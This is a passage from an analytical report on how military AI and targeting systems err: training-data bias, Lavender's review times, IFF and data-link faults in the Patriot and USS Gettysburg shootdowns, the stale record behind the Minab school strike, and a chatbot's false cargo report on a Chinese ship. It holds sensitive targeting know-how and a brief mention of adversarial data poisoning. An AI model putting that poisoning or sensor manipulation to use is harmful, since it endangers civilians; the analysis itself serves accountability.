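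The check also depended on what counted as a correct answer. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training team, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. If they relied on the same phone records as the model, they could have repeated its mistakes. The sample also measured only whether the people listed were affiliated with Hamas, so it could miss an error that B. said was common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, who could then be bombed in his place.

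The dispute over human review is just as important. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checked only whether the target was male, because the armed wings have no women. This check could catch few errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 selected people are civilians and 90 of them are men. The check removes the ten women and leaves 90 civilians among 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

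Israel's military, the IDF, rejects most of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said the database does not contain a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

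Later reporting complicates both versions. The New Zealand Herald says that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel. Even three minutes is nine times B.'s 20 seconds. If the roughly 300 soldiers in the target centre had shared 37,000 names equally, three-minute reviews would have taken each of them about six hours in total, and five-hour reviews more than 600. The same investigation found that the army at first required two pieces of human intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at certain times the only check was the target's sex.

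The 20-second figure is therefore one officer's account of his own work during one period, not an average for the army. The longer reviews do not rebut his main claim, because several people describe a period when checks became very thin. The IDF's directives may have required independent verification at the time, but a rule does not show what tired officers under pressure actually did.

The denial that any predictive system exists is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranks the results and sets the threshold, and that people make the final decisions. Such a score is a prediction about who is a militant, even if it is not a list of approved targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*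 reasonably argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

Some of the officers defended Lavender. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and the IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had made the human-led process more accurate. Either claim could be true, because grief and anger can bias an analyst too. Testing them would require giving analysts and software the same cases and comparing both with independently established answers. The New Zealand Herald mentions one audit in which a language-processing tool proved less accurate than a human officer would have been. That tool was not Lavender, so the audit is weak evidence about Lavender's scores, but it is a reason to ask for a comparison before accepting that the software is less biased than the analysts.

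### What the remedies cannot fix

Checking for bias naturally starts with a data audit. Auditors record where each example came from, who labelled it, when, and on what evidence, then recheck a sample of labels against sources the original labellers did not use. This can expose missing examples of grain carriers, duplicated images and "confirmations" that came from an earlier version of the model. Blanchard and Bruun warn that audits are difficult when several organisations have contributed data or a company keeps its system secret. Even with full access, auditors cannot recover examples that nobody collected. If they are instructed to class civil defence workers as militants, they will also pass that label as correct.

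Results by subgroup show which groups the system gets wrong most often. Suppose the ship classifier raises 200 false alarms among 10,000 harmless ships, the 2% rate used earlier. If 500 of the ships are grain carriers and they account for 100 of the false alarms, their false-alarm rate is 20%, while the rate for all the other ships is about 1%. The overall rate does not show this difference. When a system classifies people, testers could compare men with women, one district with another, and residents with displaced families. But they have to think of the right groups beforehand and find enough verified cases in each. Blanchard and Bruun mention people in wheelchairs, whom a system may fail to recognise because they are missing from its training data. If they are also missing from the test data, a breakdown by subgroup will not reveal the failure.

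Once testers have found a neglected group, engineers can resample the data, which means using that group's examples more often in training. If they use each of the 50 grain-carrier images 20 times, the model trains on 1,000 grain-carrier examples instead of 50. This stops the warships from dominating the training, but there are still only 50 different grain-carrier images. If five of them are mislabeled, the training set now has 100 mislabeled examples. If resampling changes the share of threats in the data, engineers must also apply the base-rate correction described earlier.

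Synthetic data, which are artificial images or records generated from real ones, can supply some of the missing variety. Engineers with a good three-dimensional model of a missile could produce pictures of it from directly above, which might have helped the Air Force program. They can also produce pictures of a grain carrier in fog. But they cannot generate an accurate picture of a weapon they have never seen, or discover how families will use their phones under bombardment. A simulation contains only what its designers already believe, so if they are wrong about how civilians behave, the error will appear in every synthetic civilian. Good performance on synthetic images is therefore poor evidence that a system will work well on real ones.

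Engineers can also design the software to reject inputs that differ too much from its training data. An analyst would then see "unfamiliar image" instead of "naval supply ship, 0.85". The software needs a separate measure of how unusual an input is, because the model's own confidence is not enough. In the Air Force test, a rule to reject anything below 80% confidence would have accepted pictures that the program scored at 90%.

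Of these remedies, refusal is the most useful in the first weeks against a new opponent, because it does not require labelled examples of the new equipment. But if the software refuses 5% of 10,000 ships, people have to examine another 500 cases, more than twice the 209 alarms in the earlier calculation. The number will rise when conditions change quickly, and busy staff may respond by loosening the rule. Refusal also fails when an input looks familiar but means something different, as when a militant's brother starts using his old phone and it still produces familiar data.

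These methods are designed for accidental errors. An adversary may also corrupt training data deliberately, or change what the sensors see so that a model produces the wrong output. Records of where data came from, limits on who can alter them, and a separate test set controlled by someone else all make this harder. They offer less protection when false information comes from a trusted source, because the record of its origin will look normal.

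The remedies also don't settle who should count as a threat. A model trained to find "people affiliated with Hamas" could be accurate and well balanced and still select a police clerk, because the label covers him. Preventing that requires changing the definition, which is a decision for commanders and their lawyers. Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that unaddressed bias can affect compliance with the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and, especially, on taking precautions before an attack. An army that knows its training labels include civil defence workers can expect false alarms about them and check for them before it strikes.

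## Finding faults in software, sensors and databases

A well-trained model can still contribute to a false alarm if the ordinary software, radios or records around it are faulty, as when the fusion software attached a frigate's radar signal to the *Marta*. Operators can often find these faults with a simple comparison, if they know to make it.

### Tracks with the wrong identity

A radar reports a new set of points every few seconds, and tracking software has to match each point to an aircraft. For each track, the software predicts the next position from the last known speed and course, draws a search area around the prediction, and picks the nearest point inside. This works well when aircraft are far apart. When a friendly jet and a hostile drone pass close to each other, both points may fall inside both search areas, and the software can swap them. The drone is then labeled "friendly" and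 the jet "hostile", causing both a missed threat and a false alarm.

The operator sees two labelled symbols meet and separate. Afterwards the "drone" flies at 450 knots and the "jet" at 100, which suggests that the labels have been swapped. Opening the history of both tracks would show the sudden changes in speed. The software could also set both labels to "unknown" after a close crossing until new evidence confirms them, but this is safe only if the crew does not treat "unknown" as "hostile".

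Ships, aircraft and missile batteries send each other their tracks over radio networks called data links. To merge the tracks, their systems must agree on the time and on where each of them is. If a jet flies at 250 metres per second and one ship's clock is four seconds out, that ship's system will place the jet a kilometre from where the others do. Software that merges only reports within 500 metres of each other will keep both tracks. The operator then sees a friendly jet with an unidentified aircraft behind it, making every turn four seconds later.

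An unidentified aircraft four seconds behind a friendly jet could be a real pursuer or a false track caused by a clock error, so the operator should look at the other aircraft. If every friendly jet has an unidentified follower four seconds behind it, the clock is wrong. An error in a ship's own position instead shifts all its tracks by the same distance in the same direction.

A lost signal is hard to notice because many systems keep a symbol moving along its last known course for a while after the measurements stop. An aircraft that has turned away to land may therefore appear to be still flying towards the fleet. A display that shows the age of the last real measurement would reveal the loss.

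### When a friendly aircraft does not answer

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is an enemy. The transponder may be broken, the codes may be out of date, or the software may attach the reply to another track.

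Suppose that 20 friendly jets and one enemy missile are in the air. If the equipment receives replies from 98% of friendly aircraft, an average of 0.4 jets will be silent along with the missile, so a silent track has about a 71% chance of being the missile. If a fault loses half the replies, ten jets will be silent and the chance falls to 9%. The screen may show "no reply" in both cases, but the operator can check for a fault by interrogating an aircraft that is certainly friendly, such as one in plain sight. If that aircraft doesn't answer either, silence from other tracks is very weak evidence that they are hostile.

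The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved both misclassification and missing identification. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to Small Wars Journal, the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment. The Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, and the battery's crew received no reply identifying it as friendly. On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

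The Defense Science Board's review criticised IFF's poor performance and the weak links between air-defence systems. Someone who had tracked the Tornado home from its target would have had good reason to think it was a jet, but a battery without that track could judge only the last part of the flight, when the aircraft was descending towards it.

### How the USS Gettysburg shot down a US jet

Just before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reconstructs the night from the Navy's 152-page investigation.

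The Navy launched strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen around 5 p.m. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the cruiser Gettysburg had no working Link 16, the data link that connects the ships and jets. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the fleet. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who raised his concern with his superiors. When the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. But two jets were still in the air, labeled "unknown".

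The Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The crew of the first jet saw one of them turn towards their aircraft and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet and exploded in the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A faster order could not have saved the first jet. It would have had little chance of protecting the second, because both missiles launched within about a minute, but it would have mattered more for the third.

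TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's IFF sometimes displayed stale returns, failed to show replies in one of its modes, or failed to match replies with the ships' shared tracks. The sailors on watch did not know that their IFF was failing. Investigators also listed a fault in the Link 16 messages that aircraft use to report their own position and identity, so the link could be working again and still not show the crew where the friendly jets were. The cruiser had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagement because its helicopter was landing, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

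That crew had three apparent reasons to think the aircraft was hostile: IFF had not identified it as friendly, the data link had not shown a friendly jet there, and every friendly aircraft had supposedly landed. None was good evidence, because both systems were faulty and not every friendly aircraft had landed. Testing IFF on known friendly aircraft could have exposed its fault earlier in the night. Calling the carrier to ask how many jets were still in the air would have been an even better check, because the answer would not have depended on the cruiser's electronics.

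The investigators blamed people as well as the equipment. They found that the decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. The Navy removed him from his post the following month. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. Its watch team did not help the captain regain an accurate picture of the situation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from poor equipment and limited practice.

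A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected the whole fleet, not only cruisers. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis, its warships' combat system. Ordinary software spread this fault across the fleet, and neither account of the Gettysburg investigation attributes the error to machine learning. Small Wars Journal describes a future in which a bad AI model repeats its error everywhere at once, in contrast to the single faulty battery of 2003. More than 30 American warships fought in these operations, so the shared fault was not enough to cause a shootdown by itself. On the Gettysburg, it coincided with a degraded network, an unexpected change of plan and a crew that thought no friendly aircraft were in the air.

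### Records that have gone out of date

A record can become wrong without any equipment failing. If one building in 1,000 changes its use each year, a list of 1,000 military buildings will contain about ten wrong entries after ten years. An operator who opens a wrong entry sees a name, a category and exact coordinates, just as in the other 990.

A record's "last updated" date can be newer than its evidence, because the date changes even when an analyst only corrects a spelling. Each record therefore needs a second date, for the latest image or report that supports its category. An operator can then compare the category with a recent image and search other databases for remarks about the same coordinates.

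The American system makes that search difficult. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter information by hand. The US Government Accountability Office wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, is years late, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. At least two systems that analysts use to record remarks about images have historically not been connected to MIDB.

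According to that doctrine, MIDB is also the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so checking one list against the other provides little independent confirmation. If MIDB wrongly records a school as a naval building, the school can appear on the target list and be missing from the no-strike list because of that one error.

Updating old records takes so much work that armed forces can't leave it until a war is about to start. In the mid-2010s, some American records on Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts to correct them by hand. A similar effort begun in 2017 for several thousand targets in North Korea took more than a year, even with new satellite images.

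### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of the same compound. A New York Times analysis, republished by TribLive, shows that precision strikes hit at least six Guard buildings as well as the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, concluded that each building had taken a "picture perfect" hit. This suggests an error in the target list rather than a missile that went off course.

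The death toll is disputed. Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 teachers (Aydogan, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, 2026). Amnesty International counts 156 people, including 120 children (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). Iran's Press TV gives a total of 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12 (relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike*, 2026). Femena's introduction to Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026) also gives a total of 168, but with 110 students among them. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

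Some of these differences may come from confusion over whether 168 was the number of children or of all the dead. AFP's reporters could not reach the site to verify the toll, according to *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that every figure came from sources linked to the Iranian government (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Human Rights Watch, however, matched some names on the victim lists with identifying details on body bags and caskets.

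Satellite images show that the school building and the base shared a compound in 2013. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes a 2018 image of brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and commented on them in a digital tool. According to the June report in the Los Angeles Times, this tool had no link to the official targeting database, and the information never reached commanders. The analyst also told one other person that the building appeared to be a school, according to the New York Times. Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the record.

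The New York Times found that targeting officials used imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. That imagery would date from about 2019, when the fence was already up and the playground markings had appeared, so unless the picture was poor, it probably showed a school. A newer image would have made the mistake more obvious. TVN24's *Nowe doniesienia o ataku na szkołę w Iranie*, a Polish summary of CNN's reporting, mentions pictures from December 2025 that show dozens of people, probably children, in the schoolyard. The old image is only part of the explanation, because someone also had to compare the image with the record and change the word "naval".

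Three people told CNN that the targeting systems also flagged some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review, but that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first and had not reached many fixed sites. This order made sense for protecting American forces, because a missile launcher can move overnight. It also meant planners knew, or could have known, which records nobody had checked.

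American doctrine offers a further, optional step called target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, did vet targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone started this optional process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Even if someone did, officials would have had to look beyond MIDB to find the 2019 remarks.

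No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. A review would at least have made someone responsible for looking for a school, though officials involved in the Pentagon investigation said it was unclear whether one would have raised questions about Minab.

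By late 2026, the US had published no findings on the Iran school strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Investigators submitted their report in April, according to one person familiar with it. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to delay its release, while draft defence bills in Congress would force them to hand it over. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not explained the cause of the strike.

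The main public official finding therefore comes from the United Nations, whose fact-finding mission on Iran found in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime. The mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*), which does not answer the finding about verification.

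### The dispute over AI's role

Most of the detail about AI comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon investigation and spoke to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times published in September. They said that the school entered Maven with its old classification as a Guard facility and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The public evidence suggests that the mistake was already in the database. It does not show that an AI model misidentified the school as a naval building.

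Those officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because if Maven was not built to flag such flaws, it didn't malfunction, but staff who believed it would flag them may have skipped a check themselves.

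CNN's sources, however, say that warnings about stale data existed and that commanders set them aside. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the databases but not in Maven, or the people who saw them were not the people who trusted Maven. The unreleased report may settle this with logs of what each person saw. Engineers need to fix the display if the warnings never reached Maven's users, but the problem is one of command if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead.

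The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This stronger claim has less support and conflicts with Manson's account that language models did not find the targets. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that Claude suggested the school.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that former officials blame people, not AI, for the error. The chronology supports them, since the record was wrong for years before the war and several human reviews failed to correct it even without time pressure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades.

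Critics respond that a wrong record does no harm until someone acts on it, and that automation leaves people less time to catch it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack caused the rush, but software that prepares target lists in minutes made the demand easier to meet.

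The former officials better explain where the error began, while the critics plausibly explain why nobody caught it in February. But slower work had not caught the error before, which weakens the critics' case. The former officials' case also has a weakness, because "human error" includes the decision to run a faster process on records that carried warnings. To measure how much speed mattered, investigators would need to know how long anyone spent on the Minab record and whether comparable targets were more likely to be removed from the list when they got a longer review.

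### Would a check against public maps have worked?

The Los Angeles Times reported in June that some targeting experts hope for automated checks of targets against public sites such as Google Maps, and that the Pentagon had just introduced an AI project along these lines. Such a program would look up each target's coordinates on a public map and alert a person if the map shows a school or hospital there.

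For Minab, the claim depends first on whether a map labelled the building as a school before the strike, which is an open question. Reuters (2026) found other public evidence in archived copies of the school's own website, which described the school as next to a Guard compound. A person searching for the school by name could have found this easily, but a program that began with coordinates would have needed to connect the website to the building.

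It would also have needed a sensible search distance. Livingstone puts the school less than 100 yards from the naval installation. A program that searched only within the building's outline could miss a map label placed on the street outside. One that searched within 100 yards might also mark several real Guard buildings as schools, and an analyst would have to work out which one was the school.

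That extra work may be acceptable. In the list of 1,000 buildings, ten have become civilian. If the program flags six of those ten and 5% of the other 990, it produces about 56 alerts, of which 11% are correct. At half an hour per alert, four analysts can check them all in a seven-hour shift. Those 28 hours of work would remove six civilian buildings from the list, which is well worth the time.

Commanders might ignore a general warning about old data because it barely changes the odds. If 800 of the 1,000 records in this example are stale, including all ten wrong ones, the warning raises the chance that a building is civilian only from 1% to 1.25%. A map alert, such as "possible school at this address", raises it to 11% and gives the analyst something specific to check. A commander in a hurry would have more reason to stop for that alert than for a warning that appears on 800 records.

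The check would still miss four of the ten buildings, so the absence of an alert does not prove that a target is military. An enemy could also label an arms depot as a school. A map label should therefore lead someone to examine a recent image and should not automatically remove the target.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how good it is without knowing how many targets it examined, how many errors it missed and how many false alerts it raised. Its performance also depends on its sources, because a program that rereads only the MIDB entry for Minab would find a naval facility with valid coordinates and nothing to contradict it.

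Connecting the databases would have been more likely than a map check to prevent the strike, because the 2019 remarks certainly existed. A simple program could have matched the remarks to the target by location and shown both on one screen. But commanders could have set aside an alert from either one, as they did other warnings. To prevent that, a target with an unresolved alert could stay off the strike list until a named officer has looked at a current image and recorded what it shows.

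## Checking reports and plans written with language models

Language models can add statements to an intelligence report that were never true and are not in any database. By contrast, the database entry that described the Minab school as a naval building was out of date, but it had once been true and an analyst could look it up. Comparing databases will not expose statements that a model invented, so someone has to check where each sentence came from.

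### How a gap in the evidence becomes a claim

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large collection of text. Further training on graded answers makes the output more useful and usually more accurate, but no step in the calculation checks whether the finished sentence is true.

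Tools for intelligence staff often add a search step, which finds documents related to the question and passes extracts to the model. This helps if the right document exists and the search finds it. If the extracts lack a fact, the model may still make up a plausible one.

Suppose a ship's manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps and gives no details about the buyer. An analyst asks a chatbot whether any of the cargo could support a nuclear weapons program. Uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps, but so do dairies and packaging factories. The chatbot runs a search and finds an article on enrichment and an intercepted message in which someone mentions "the special order". It writes that the pumps are "consistent with uranium enrichment". The analyst asks for a shorter version and gets "the ship is carrying enrichment components". No source supports that claim, even though the wording changed only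 slightly at each step.

The analyst's question contributed to the error. Someone who asked what these pumps are normally used for would probably have read about dairies.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests also encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model can raise its expected score by guessing even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise its expected score only when that chance was above 90%. An intelligence agency could use this penalty in its own tests, although it would not help with a false claim that the model rates as nearly certain.

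### Why the error is hard to measure

Testers can count the ship classifier's false alarms because every image gets a score and the navy sets a threshold. A chatbot returns a paragraph that may contain no score. It also has no fixed threshold, because a small change in the question can change its answer from "possible" to "likely".

Some systems can show the probability of each token, but that number measures how likely the wording is, not whether the statement is true. A model may split its probability among five ways of stating the same true fact, or assign a very high probability to a familiar phrase that is false. An analyst can ask the chatbot how confident it is, but the percentage in its reply is also generated text, and nobody should rely on it until testers have checked such percentages against the facts.

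Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a partial check in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their software asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If the answers differ widely in meaning, the model is probably guessing. This can catch answers the model makes up arbitrarily, but it is much less useful when a misleading document leads to the same wrong answer every time.

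Testers can also check every statement in a sample of finished reports. If 98% of the statements are correct and errors are independent, a report with 40 statements still has a 55% chance of containing at least one false one. The percentage also counts a misspelled port and an invented nuclear cargo equally.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, argues that reliability tests suit classifiers better than systems that produce plans or predict an enemy's intentions. An operator can, at least in principle, verify that an object is an enemy vehicle and have engineers retrain a faulty model, but nobody can verify a prediction in advance, and people may dispute it even afterwards. A claim about what a ship is carrying, however, is either right or wrong, so people can catch a false one by ordinary checking.

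### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes such an error. The error occurred that spring, during the war with Iran, and concerned a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) held in government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program.

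The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. This step may have done as much damage as the first. It added no evidence about the cargo, but military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, whereas most people know to be careful with an answer in a chat window.

The report circulated through the military, and American forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft had taken off and an armed boarding party was getting ready before officials examined the report more closely. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that the officials checked the original data and found inconsistencies in the identification of the cargo. They learned that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

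Human review therefore worked, but very late. The officials seem to have needed only the original data to doubt the report, and someone could have compared the two before the analyst sent it.

### How strong the evidence is

The account rests on four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that all four described the move to intercept the ship, but only two described preparations to board it. One person said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The first part is a factual claim, while the second is a judgement about what China would have done, for which there is little public evidence.

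Many news organisations repeated CNN's story, so their number adds almost nothing to its credibility. Some also made its claims stronger, as people can when they summarise, with or without a chatbot. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near-attack, whereas CNN's sources described preparations to board the ship. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* refers in its introduction to "nuclear arms on board", although the reported claim was about components.

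CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. CNN also did not say where the ship was going, AFP noted in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). The ship's name and the exact date are not public. TechRadar points out that nobody has said what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

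These gaps make it hard to say what kind of error this was. The chatbot may have invented a link between the cargo and a weapons program, which would fit news reports that call the error a hallucination, but it could also have misread an ambiguous manifest, retrieved intelligence about another ship, or answered a leading question. To find out, investigators would need the analyst's exact question, the documents the system retrieved and the full reply. One source told CNN that the episode was not isolated, but nobody can estimate how often such errors happen without details of other cases.

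American intelligence made a very similar mistake in 1993, long before chatbots, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. So the 2026 episode supports the complaint by one of CNN's sources that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," but not the broader claim that analysts make more errors with AI than without it.

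Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons later asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. The material the senators released does not independently establish what happened, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. In late October, two senior House Democrats cited the ship in a letter to President Trump and requested a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Both letters rely on public reports of the incident.

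China's state-run Global Times published a response from academics. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University on the danger of putting speed before verification. This analyst's comment does not show how Beijing would have responded to a boarding.

### GenAI.mil and the spread of chatbots

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial language models for summarising documents, drafting text and analysing information. The site is intended for the department's roughly three million military and civilian personnel. It began with a government version of Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon has since added models from other companies.

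TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. That is over 40% of the intended users, but many may have tried it only briefly. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the average is 23 prompts per person, or about one a week. Even with such light use, if one prompt in 100,000 put a serious false claim into a circulated report, 30 million prompts would produce 300 such reports.

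No public evidence connects GenAI.mil to the Chinese ship. The Pentagon launched it for unclassified work, including sensitive material, whereas the analyst's chatbot reportedly drew on secret signals intelligence. That suggests the analyst either used a tool on a classified network or pasted secret material into one not approved for it. According to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so knowing which tool the analyst used may tell us little about its accuracy.

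Intelligence agencies have good reasons to use such tools. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes National Security Agency software that identifies speakers in intercepted foreign communications and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. Fortune (2024) recounts an earlier project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking in which AI-assisted analysis of unclassified data found far more than human analysis alone. More findings are useful only if most are correct, but an agency that refused these tools would probably miss things in material that nobody had time to read.

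The CIA has used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He has also said that analysts are still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite such work, so the CIA is expanding its use of AI before it has settled how to check the results.

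### When several agencies agree

A commander who doubts one report may ask whether other agencies agree. If three agencies put the same manifest into the same language model and ask similar questions, all three may wrongly report nuclear components, and the commander will see what look like three separate assessments. As the earlier arithmetic on independent evidence showed, a second opinion that shares the first one's errors adds very little.

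The agencies can also copy one another without meaning to. After the first agency circulates its report, the second agency's search tool finds it, and the chatbot repeats the claim in a new report. An analyst at a third agency asks what others have concluded and gets two reports that appear to confirm each other. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it is much older than AI. With automated search and drafting, it can happen in minutes, and a reworded claim is harder to recognise as a copy.

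Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion essay that calls this risk "synthetic consensus". The essay contrasts it with the advice President Obama received in 2011 on whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. His advisers gave different estimates based on much the same intelligence. If software had merged their views into a single figure, such as 63.7%, Obama would have had a more precise-looking estimate but less information about why they disagreed.

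The essay argues its point without measuring it, and nobody has published a count of how often agencies repeat each other's AI errors. CNN's sources also said that different parts of the government use different tools. That variety should help somewhat, but tools with different names may run the same model, and even models from different companies chose the same wrong answers surprisingly often in the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier. The commander should therefore ask which model each agency used and how many original sources there are, since three agencies' reports based on one manifest count as one source.

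### Plans built on a false premise

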